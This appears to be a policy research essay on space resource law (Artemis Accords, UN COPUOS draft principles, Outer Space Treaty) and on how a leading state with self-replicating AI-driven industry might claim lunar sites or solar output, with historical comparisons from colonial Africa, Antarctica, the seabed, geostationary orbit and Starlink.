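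Russia and China haven't signed the Artemis Accords. When Donald Trump issued an order supporting space mining in April 2020, Russia's space agency accused the United States of trying to expropriate space and compared the order to past seizures of territory. Russia and China plan their own research station near the Moon's south pole, with a separate group of partners. But China has brought about 3.7 kilograms of lunar soil to Earth and plans to test making bricks from lunar soil on the Moon, so the disagreement with the United States seems to be more about who sets the rules than about whether anyone may use lunar material.

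On 6 September 2026 Trump posted a picture of the Moon captioned "The Moon is Ours". The post is better understood as a statement without legal effect than as a violation of the Outer Space Treaty, which is how Milovanovic (2026) describes it in *Trump claims the US owns the moon*. Infox.ru's *Трамп опубликовал изображение Луны с подписью «Луна наша»* (2026) notes that the post contained no legal decision about ownership. Even if it had, the claim would fail under Article II of the treaty. International courts have sometimes held a country to a public promise by its leader, but a leader can't take away other countries' rights by announcing it. An order Trump signed in late 2025 is likely to matter more. Infox.ru reports that it aims to return astronauts to the Moon by 2028 and begin work on a permanent base by 2030.

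### The UN drafts

The UN has tried to find common ground through its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which set up a working group on space resources in 2021. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* gives the group's plan, which ends in 2027 with recommended principles for the committee to agree on by consensus. The General Assembly might then adopt the principles, but they would not be binding.

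A first version, the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), appeared in March 2025. Steven Freeland, the Australian law professor who wrote it, put ideas with general support in one part and disputed ones in another. The first part repeats the ban on appropriation almost word for word. The disputed part includes a statement that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which would settle the mining dispute in favor of the position that the Artemis signatories already hold. It also includes safety zones and a proposal to avoid destroying any celestial body that contains resources.

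States made little progress toward agreement at their meeting that May. The National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), on the full committee's session that year, records that some members called national mining laws incompatible with Article II while others defended them. Mexico, which is party to the Moon Agreement and has signed the Artemis Accords, insisted on compatibility with the existing treaties and on shared benefits, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that states still disagreed about what "space resources" means.

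In July, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) kept the extraction sentence in place and added proposals from individual members, which the group had yet to discuss in detail. One would have states consider a special international body to ensure that mining follows the law and benefits everyone. Another cites the Artemis Accords with approval and calls for voluntary principles that give investors predictability. The two proposals differ on whether anyone should have authority over national governments.

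Space Renaissance International reports that in September 2025 negotiators provisionally added wording to the main text on non-appropriation, saying in effect that extraction is not appropriation. The separate sentence was still on the disputed list in October, so the addition was a sign of growing support rather than an agreement.

At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026, Freeland promised a consolidated draft by early September and said the group was aiming for consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) says that Freeland selected, combined or removed the earlier alternatives to produce the September draft. States can still renegotiate all of it. Even if they approve a sentence on extraction, it will be only a recommendation about how to read Article II, although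 governments and courts might come to rely on it.

Agreement could still fail over an unrelated dispute. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, explains that all 110 COPUOS members must accept every decision, and that in June 2026 they couldn't agree even on a report of their own session. One obstacle was that the United States objected to the phrase "developing countries", which China and others wanted to keep. Writing from Moscow, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, expect the principles to attract wide support but call them a compromise that leaves the fundamental disagreements in place.

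### Four things a Leader might do

A Leader could carry out most of a resource grab without openly breaking the treaty. The table shows the current legal position on each of the four main steps.

| Act | Position today | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Mining an asteroid | lawful under some national laws, disputed between states | whether using up a whole asteroid appropriates it |
| Filling a lunar site with factories | building is lawful, owning the ground isn't | when occupation turns into appropriation |
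| Placing collectors around the Sun | lawful on a small scale | how much sunlight one party may take |
| Keeping rivals out | unlawful | how far a safety zone may go |

American law lets a licensed American company mine an asteroid and own what it extracts, but the company can't own the asteroid itself, so a rival could mine it too. Both would have to avoid harmful interference with each other, which might be impossible on a body a few hundred metres across, and the first to arrive would have an obvious argument for telling the second to go elsewhere. Taking Mercury apart would be a much harder test of the law, because the Outer Space Treaty bans owning a planet but has no rule against using one up.

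On the Moon, the factories would spread without anyone claiming land. NASA's proposed lunar factory covers a disc 120 metres across. The lunar peaks with almost constant sunlight cover about one square kilometre, so 88 factories would fill them, and a single seed factory would reach that number in fewer than seven doublings. Rivals would still have a right of free access to the peaks under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, but the factories would leave them nowhere to land.

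A site can be closed off with much less equipment. In 2016 Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski imagined a solar telescope on one of these peaks that could work only if nobody disturbed it. Its owner would have a scientific reason to exclude everyone else and in effect control the peak. *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities* (Ünüvar, 2025) describes growing competition between research and commerce at the south pole. The UN draft prioritizes research and the mining that supports it, so a Leader would have a reason to call its first factories a research station.

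Safety zones would extend this control. A zone reaching one kilometre beyond the edge of NASA's factory would cover 3.5 square kilometres, over 300 times the area of the factory. The Artemis Accords make such zones temporary, but an industry that keeps copying itself has no obvious end date.

Article VIII also does not clearly cover self-copying factories. It treats objects "constructed" on the Moon as a kind of launched object, but robots would make later generations of factories from lunar soil, which was never launched. Most lawyers would probably still assign these factories to whoever built them. But a state gets jurisdiction over an object by registering it, and the UN drafts leave the registration of objects built from space resources for later work.

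### Whether a Dyson swarm would be legal

Stone claims that capturing the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm would be legal today, and this is right for the early stages. States are free to use outer space, and thousands of satellites already collect sunlight without anyone's permission. States have not limited how much sunlight one party may collect. The UN drafts would leave this gap open, because their definition of space resources contains a bracketed phrase that excludes solar energy and satellite orbits. The Moon Agreement wouldn't cover sunlight either, though it would cover the asteroids or planets that supplied the material for the swarm.

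The claim becomes much weaker as the swarm grows. Article II bans appropriation by use throughout outer space. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. Other states rejected this, but they allow satellites to occupy positions there for years. Each satellite takes up one position for a limited time, under international coordination of radio frequencies. A swarm that permanently caught nearly all sunlight would leave almost none for anyone else, so it should count as "appropriation by means of use" if anything in open space does.

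A swarm could also breach the duty of due regard by shading other people's collectors or Earth. Collectors that blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would cool it by about 0.7 °C, calculated from the same radiation balance as the warming from waste heat. The Leader could avoid shading Earth by leaving a gap in the swarm, losing little sunlight because Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

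So Stone's claim holds for a small swarm but probably fails for a complete one, and the treaty sets no threshold between them. By the time a swarm is large enough to look like appropriation, its owner may be too far ahead of its rivals for a legal ruling to change much.

The law is clear only on openly keeping rivals out, which would violate free access under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. Blocking launches by force would also violate the UN Charter, except in self-defence. Article IV bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but in open space it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The treaty's right to visit other states' installations applies only on celestial bodies, so rivals could ask to inspect a factory on the Moon but not a collector in orbit around the Sun.

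### What could stop a Leader that ignored the law

No court has automatic power over the most likely Leaders. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China haven't accepted it for disputes in general. Each of the three can also veto action by the UN Security Council.

A separate convention of 1972 covers damage by space objects, but the main precedent is a small settlement. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. The convention's claims procedure compensates people for damage but offers no obvious way to recover lost access to the Sun.

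Domestic law has more force. A company's home government can refuse a licence, fine the company or seize its assets. The company might move to a more permissive country, but Article VII also makes the state it launches from liable for damage, so that state has a reason to be careful. None of this helps if the home government supports the grab or is itself the Leader.

Other countries could refuse to recognise the Leader's title, ban imports of its materials or impose sanctions. Like an embargo on parts, these measures would work best before the industry became self-sufficient. The law would therefore lose most of its leverage as the stakes rose, unless the Leader's owners still had a great deal to lose on Earth.

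A Leader might also leave the treaty. Large powers sometimes abandon agreements that constrain them. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, six months after giving notice. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law, which would bind a state even after it left. But a country willing to leave the treaty over this ban might not care about customary law either.

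Staying in the treaty would probably suit the Leader better. It would own more equipment in space than anyone else, so it would benefit most from Article VIII. Leaving would give rivals a year's warning and weaken the Leader's case if they interfered with its factories. The Leader could avoid these problems by staying in and interpreting "use" broadly. It is also more likely to dispute the treaty's meaning than to breach it openly, because other governments may hesitate to impose sanctions when the law is uncertain.

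### Proposals for new rules

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for working out how to govern space resources before AI makes rapid expansion possible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists several possible restrictions. States could ban the use of certain types or amounts of space resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. They could also begin with norms or non-binding agreements. Any of these could be temporary or take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

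Sharing rules would address the Leader's share most directly. If every country were entitled to part of the output, ownership would no longer depend on who landed early. The UN's 2025 drafts list rules on benefit sharing as a possible topic for later work, and one member proposed that states explore ways to share the benefits fairly. Neither text sets any shares. Space Renaissance International opposes an international authority that would approve or manage mining, and prefers consultation between states. Private investors would pay less for a mine if they had to give away an unknown part of its output. Agreeing on a fixed percentage in advance would partly meet that objection, but someone would still have to collect it from a Leader that no longer depended on Earth.

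80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. States set a small precedent in 1988, when they agreed to reserve positions in geostationary orbit, in certain radio bands, for every country, including those with no satellites. Allocating the Moon or the Sun's output would be harder, because states would have to amend Article II or at least read it generously. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a majority couldn't impose a division on the Leader.

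Caps on early claims look easier to accept. Suppose no state could use more than 1 per cent of the Sun's output until all had agreed on how to divide the rest. That allowance would be 190 billion times the world's present energy use, so an industry starting from today's level would need about 37 doublings to reach it. If industry doubled every year, the cap would not limit any state for decades. But by the time it did, the Leader would be strong enough to ignore it.

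A related problem is that a cap on total resource use would leave little time to slow down if the economy were growing very fast. In 2019 Elvis and Milligan proposed that humanity use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because an economy that has used that much is only three doublings from using everything. Those doublings would take decades at the growth rates of recent centuries, but only three years if the economy doubled every year.

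A moratorium on lunar industry would be simpler to check, because treaty members can ask to visit each other's installations on the Moon. 80,000 Hours objects that serious delays may need more multilateral agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments fear that adversaries will dominate space. Industry would also be difficult to define, since even a research station that makes its own oxygen runs a small chemical plant. A moratorium would favour whoever broke it, because even a year's secret head start could be decisive if machines copied themselves monthly.

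Even a moratorium that everyone obeyed might not help the Leader's rivals. Suppose the Leader has 40 per cent of world output when the moratorium begins, and everyone sends seeds in proportion to their output on the day it ends. If rivals spend the delay copying the Leader's technology and its share of output falls to 20 per cent, it gets 20 per cent of space. If its economy keeps growing faster than theirs and its share rises to 90 per cent, it gets 90 per cent of space. Rivals should therefore want a delay only if they expect to catch up on Earth, or if they can use the time to agree on a division that doesn't depend on output.

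Governments can agree quickly when they want to. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties on space in June 1966 and signed the Outer Space Treaty seven months later, building on principles that the UN had adopted in 1963. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, so each had something to gain from a rule that stopped the winner from claiming the Moon. The same reasoning could apply to an agreement on dividing space, if it is made before anyone knows which country will lead in AI. A government that fears losing everything might prefer a guaranteed fifth of space to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but a country that is already clearly ahead has much less reason to sign.

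## Historical cases of claims to unowned resources

In the Forethought essay, Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Nobody can test that yet, but states and companies have raced for newly reachable resources before, and numerical data exist for some of those races.

We can compare these races by how much each multiplied the first mover's advantage. A country with 60 per cent of world output has 1.5 times as much as everyone else combined. If it takes 90 per cent of a resource, it has nine times as much as everyone else, which is a multiplier of 6. By the head-start formula, that requires a lead of 2.6 doublings. A multiplier of 1 means the resource was divided in proportion to output, and a large one suggests a winner-takes-all dynamic. The output shares before 1960 come from the economic historian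 Angus Maddison, whose early figures are rough.

### Colonial land

European colonial expansion is the largest case and the least like space, because people already lived on nearly all of the land, which European governments chose to see as unowned.

The first claimants were Spain and Portugal, which agreed in 1494 to divide the lands outside Europe between them along a line in the Atlantic. France and England ignored the agreement. Spain and Portugal produced about 2 per cent of world output in 1500. By around 1800 they claimed roughly 16 per cent of the world's land, though much of it was outside their actual control. Most of these claims lasted about three centuries, until nearly all their mainland American colonies broke away soon after Napoleon invaded both countries.

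European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists the 14 states that met in Berlin to agree on trade and shipping in the Congo basin. No African government took part. The conference set a rule for new claims but didn't divide up the continent. Under the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, a state that took a stretch of coast had to notify the others, so that they could object, and had to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights, which lawyers call effective occupation.

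Germany and France argued over how far the rule should extend, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. Because the rule covered only coasts, European states often claimed land in the interior without controlling it. The table compares the seven colonial powers' home economies in 1913 with the African land they held in 1914.

| Country | Share of the seven countries' output | Share of the African land they held |
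|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30% | 9% |
| Britain | 29% | 30% |
| France | 18% | 37% |
| Italy | 12% | 8% |
| Spain | 5% | 1% |
| Belgium | 4% | 8% |
| Portugal | 1% | 7% |

Timing explains part of this. Portugal had held African trading posts since the fifteenth century, while Germany claimed its first colonies in 1884. But Belgium's share began as the private property of its king, Leopold II, who started only a few years before Germany did. Larger powers accepted his claim partly because they preferred a weak neighbour in the Congo to a strong one. So a small party could get a large share if its rivals were more worried about each other. (Land area also flatters France, which held much of the Sahara.)

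Germany lost its colonies after its defeat in the First World War, about 35 years after claiming them. Most British and French colonies in Africa had become independent by the mid-1960s, about 80 years after the Berlin conference. The main Portuguese colonies there became independent in 1975.

It is harder to say whether the land increased its owners' share of the world economy. Britain's eightfold rise in its share of world output, which Davidson uses as a guide to what AI might do for the United States, was nearly complete before Britain took most of its African territory. Between 1870 and 1913, while the empire was growing fast, Britain's share fell from 9.0 to 8.2 per cent.

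Land in the Americas probably mattered more. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz estimated that replacing Britain's imported cotton with wool would have required more than 23 million acres of pasture in 1830. New land therefore lifted a resource limit at home, as the Leader would want space to do. Yet enslaved people in the United States, which had been independent for half a century, grew most of that cotton, and Britain bought it without owning the land. By 1950 the United States produced 27 per cent of world output, so the largest economic gain from British colonization went to a country that Britain no longer controlled.

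The Diplomat's *The Future of the Asian Order Will Be Decided in Space* (2019) compares space resources with those of the New World and Africa, and warns that first-mover advantages "can be ephemeral" because others can copy new technologies. Copying explains why Britain lost its industrial lead, but the inhabitants' resistance and wars in Europe mattered more in the loss of the colonies.

### Antarctica

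Antarctica is a closer match to space because it had no inhabitants. Seven countries claimed parts of it between 1908 and the early 1940s, mostly based on expeditions that soon left. Australia's claim alone covers 42 per cent of the continent. The Australian, British and New Zealand claims together cover about 57 per cent, although Argentina and Chile also claim much of the British part. Australia, Britain and New Zealand produced about 8 per cent of world output in 1950. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest powers, claimed nothing, recognised nobody else's claims, and reserved the right to make their own.

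In 1959 the seven claimants and five other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets each claimant keep its claim without requiring other countries to recognize it. While the treaty is in force, no activity can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. This is close to the opposite of the Berlin rule, which rewarded a state for establishing itself. The United States gains no title by running a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet.

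The freeze on Antarctic claims has lasted 67 years. It nearly broke down over minerals in the 1980s, when the treaty members negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. However, no company had found a deposit worth the cost of working under kilometres of ice, so governments gave up very little by agreeing to the ban. The claimants have never earned much from their 57 per cent either.

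### The seabed

In 1945 President Harry Truman made the United States the first country to claim the minerals of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed off its coasts. Other governments followed with broader claims. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shores, in zones that now cover nearly two fifths of the ocean. The United States has about 8 per cent of the area of these zones, less than its 27 per cent share of world output in 1950. China produces about 17 per cent of world output today but has less than 2 per cent of the area, excluding its disputed claims.

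This rule divided the seabed by coastline, so it benefited countries that already owned coasts. France's exclusive economic zone is nearly as large as that of the United States, and almost all of it surrounds islands and territories that France acquired as colonies. These remaining parts of its empire gave France a new resource that nobody had in mind when it colonized them.

The convention instead treats the seabed beyond these zones as the common heritage of humankind, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). No state may claim any part of it, and states must share the benefits of mining equitably. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, issues the contracts.

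According to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026), 31 exploration contracts were in force in January 2026. China accounts for five, or 16 per cent, almost exactly its share of world output. Russia, South Korea and India have three each, not counting one that Russia shares with five other countries. Nauru, Tonga and several other small states sponsor one each.

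The small states are there because of a rule for polymetallic nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on the deep seabed. A company that applies for a site has to offer an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority keeps one half for developing countries. Seven of the 19 nodule contracts lie in these reserved areas, including one held by a Chinese state company. Contractors also have to hand back part of their area over time, so an early contract can't tie up a large region permanently. A similar system could work for lunar sites if an authority existed to run it.

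The Authority has kept the division fairly even, but nobody has mined anything under it. The oldest contracts date from 2001 and cover only exploration. In July 2026 the Authority's Council again failed to finish the rules for mining, and 46 countries now want a pause or a moratorium. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that many contractors spend much less than they had planned and blame the missing rules.

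The United States never joined the convention and passed its own licensing law in 1980. It used the law mainly to renew a few old exploration licences until the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) directed officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters. One aim of the order is to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. It also requests a report on whether an international benefit-sharing scheme would be feasible.

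The main applicant for a US seabed mining permit is the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. It first sought to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, and now wants 65,000 (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). NOAA, the US ocean agency, has accepted the application as complete (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). The company expects a decision in mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

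The company has sought rights from both the Authority and the United States. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority extended a subsidiary's contract in July, while the parent company was applying to Washington. Two subsidiaries are also suing the Authority over an inquiry into whether they broke their contracts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these suits as the first contentious cases brought before the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. In the United States, conservation groups sued in September over one of the company's exploration applications, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

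A permit for 65,000 square kilometres would cover only about 1.5 per cent of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so it wouldn't give anyone a dominant share. Whether other countries start issuing their own permits matters more. An American company, Deepsea Ventures, tried to claim 60,000 square kilometres of the same zone in 1974, but the State Department declined to recognise the claim. The resource has been within technical reach for half a century, but law, cost and metal prices have delayed its use.

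Exclusive rights can be very cheap at this stage. On 19 November 2026 the US government auctioned two 20-year deep-sea mining leases in its own waters near American Samoa. One start-up placed the only bids and got both leases at the minimum price, according to *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (Wieffering, 2026). The total was $6 million for 31.5 million acres, an area almost the size of Greece, or 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The company still needs environmental approval before it can mine, and the leases face lawsuits.

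### Geostationary orbit

Geostationary satellites orbit 35,800 kilometres above the equator. Those that use the same radio frequencies have to keep apart, traditionally by about two degrees, which leaves 180 positions. The United States put the first satellite there in 1964 and for a short time was the only country using the orbit.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates satellite positions in geostationary orbit. Under its main procedure, a government files a plan for a satellite, and later filers have to avoid interfering with it. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, signed in Bogota in 1976, treats the orbit as a natural resource tied to the territory beneath it. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* cites a description of the declaration as a counterweight to "de facto appropriation" by countries with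 advanced technology. In 1977 the equatorial countries added that nobody should place a satellite above them without permission.

They could not enforce this, and satellite operators carried on. According to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002), the declaration was never taken seriously. When Colombia raised the claim again in 2015, 17 governments, including the United States, put their refusal on the ITU's record. But the original protest may have helped bring about the 1988 plan to reserve some positions for every country.

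First-come filing also let countries claim orbital positions when they couldn't launch anything. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions. After other users protested, it kept six and rented them out. Many governments filed for satellites they might never build, and according to Oberst, there were too many of these "paper satellites" for the ITU's procedures to handle.

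Today dozens of countries own the roughly 600 working satellites in this orbit, and no country has a majority. The orbit went from an American monopoly to a shared resource within a few decades, mainly because rivals could buy satellites and launches and there was still room. But an operator can keep a good position indefinitely by replacing each satellite before it wears out.

### Low orbits and radio spectrum

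Starlink has about 65 per cent of all working satellites, while the United States produces about 26 per cent of world output and SpaceX's sales are well under a thousandth of world output. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a private company taking a far larger share of a resource than its share of the world economy.

SpaceX wasn't clearly first, however. Its competitor OneWeb had earlier filings for some of the same frequencies and launched its first six satellites in February 2019, three months before the first batch of 60 Starlinks. OneWeb had to buy its launches, went bankrupt in 2020, and later paid SpaceX to carry some of its satellites. OneWeb now has about 650 satellites in orbit. SpaceX's ability to build and launch faster mattered much more than OneWeb's earlier filings and three-month lead, as the growth formulas would predict.

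The rules for low orbits are meant to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. Since 2019 the ITU has given an operator seven years to start using its frequencies. The operator must then launch a tenth of its satellites within two years of that deadline, half within five and all of them within seven. In the United States, companies that apply in the same licensing round divide the spectrum equally if their signals would interfere. Later applicants have to protect earlier ones from interference, but only for ten years.

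These rules do not limit how many satellites one company may have. They favour the company with the most rockets, because it is best able to meet the deadlines. Governments have responded by filing early for very large numbers of satellites. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 in 2021, and a Chinese institute for nearly 200,000 in December 2025.

Starlink's position is only seven years old. Its satellites last about five years, so SpaceX would lose its lead fairly quickly if it stopped launching. A colony or a mine doesn't need replacing every five years, and self-replicating industry would make its own replacements.

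### How large the advantages were

The table converts these shares into multipliers. The last column shows what a Leader with 60 per cent of world output would get if it gained the same advantage. For the international seabed, the table uses China, the largest contract holder, because no single country moved first. The table omits geostationary orbit because the American share fell from all of it to a minority, so the multiplier depends entirely on the year.

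| First mover and resource | Share of world output | Share of the resource | Multiplier | Equivalent share for the Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, land | 2% (1500) | 16% (about 1800) | 9.3 | 93% |
| Britain, land | 8% (1913) | 24% (about 1920) | 3.5 | 84% |
| Britain, Australia and New Zealand, Antarctic claims | 8% (1950) | 57% | 15 | 96% |
| United States, offshore zones | 27% (1950) | 8% | 0.24 | 26% |
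| China, international seabed contracts | 17% (2025) | 16% | 0.9 | 58% |
| United States through Starlink, working satellites | 26% (2025) | 65% | 5.3 | 89% |

The sixfold advantage in Davidson's example is within the historical range. Antarctica has the largest multiplier, but a claim there required little more than an expedition and gave almost no practical control. Starlink's share is more impressive because SpaceX had to build and launch every satellite in it.

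The multipliers are above 1 where each party could keep whatever it claimed or built, and below 1 where governments agreed on a formula such as distance from the coast. Governments wrote the rules for Antarctica and the deep seabed when neither was profitable, and it is easier to share something that has no buyers. The Leader's rivals would be negotiating over something everyone knew to be valuable, so these two cases may not show that early rules would lead to a fair division.

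### What carries over to space

Several features of these races would recur in space. Getting there is expensive, so only a few parties can take part. No authority can force a powerful state to obey, as the equatorial countries found. Owners can also lose distant property because of events at home. Spain lost most of its empire after Spain itself was invaded, and Germany lost its colonies in a war fought mainly in Europe. A Leader with factories on the Moon and its cities on Earth could lose the factories in the same way, at least at first.

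The Leader's claim to the Moon or Mercury might last much longer than 80 years. The people who lived in the colonies did a great deal to end the empires, but nobody lives on the Moon or Mercury, so only rivals would resist a claim there.

Self-replicating industry has no real precedent, but settler colonies come closest because their populations grew locally. England founded Jamestown in 1607 and France founded Quebec in 1608. By 1750 Britain's mainland colonies had over a million people, while New France had fewer than 70,000, and Britain conquered it a decade later. The British colonies attracted far more migrants, and their population doubled about every 25 years. At that rate, a one-year head start makes a colony only 3 per cent larger, so it explains almost none of the gap.

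Slow growth also gave governments time to write rules. The world took 37 years to get from Truman's declaration to the Law of the Sea convention. An economy that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would reach about 1 per cent of the Sun's output in the same time. If its machines copied themselves every month, it would get there in about three years.

The stakes would also be much larger. Seabed nodules and satellite positions have always been a tiny part of the world economy, so states could lose a dispute over them without much harm. A state that expected to lose most of the Sun's energy would have a stronger reason to fight or to sign an agreement. We can't tell from the five cases which is more likely.

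The five cases support few other firm conclusions. They were picked for their resemblance to space rather than at random, and a different list would give a different impression. Svalbard, for example, went to Norway under a 1920 treaty that gave citizens of every member state an equal right to mine there. The cases also aren't independent, because the same few powers appear in most of them and diplomats borrowed from one treaty when they wrote the next. Even the multipliers depend on what is counted. Starlink has 65 per cent of working satellites but a much smaller share of the satellites that governments have filed for.

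The 200-mile zones contained oil and fish that people already wanted, so they are the best evidence that states can divide a valuable resource without giving most of it to the first mover. But most of the countries that gained from the rule could enforce it off their own coasts with patrol boats. A country without rockets would have no comparable way to defend its share of the Moon.
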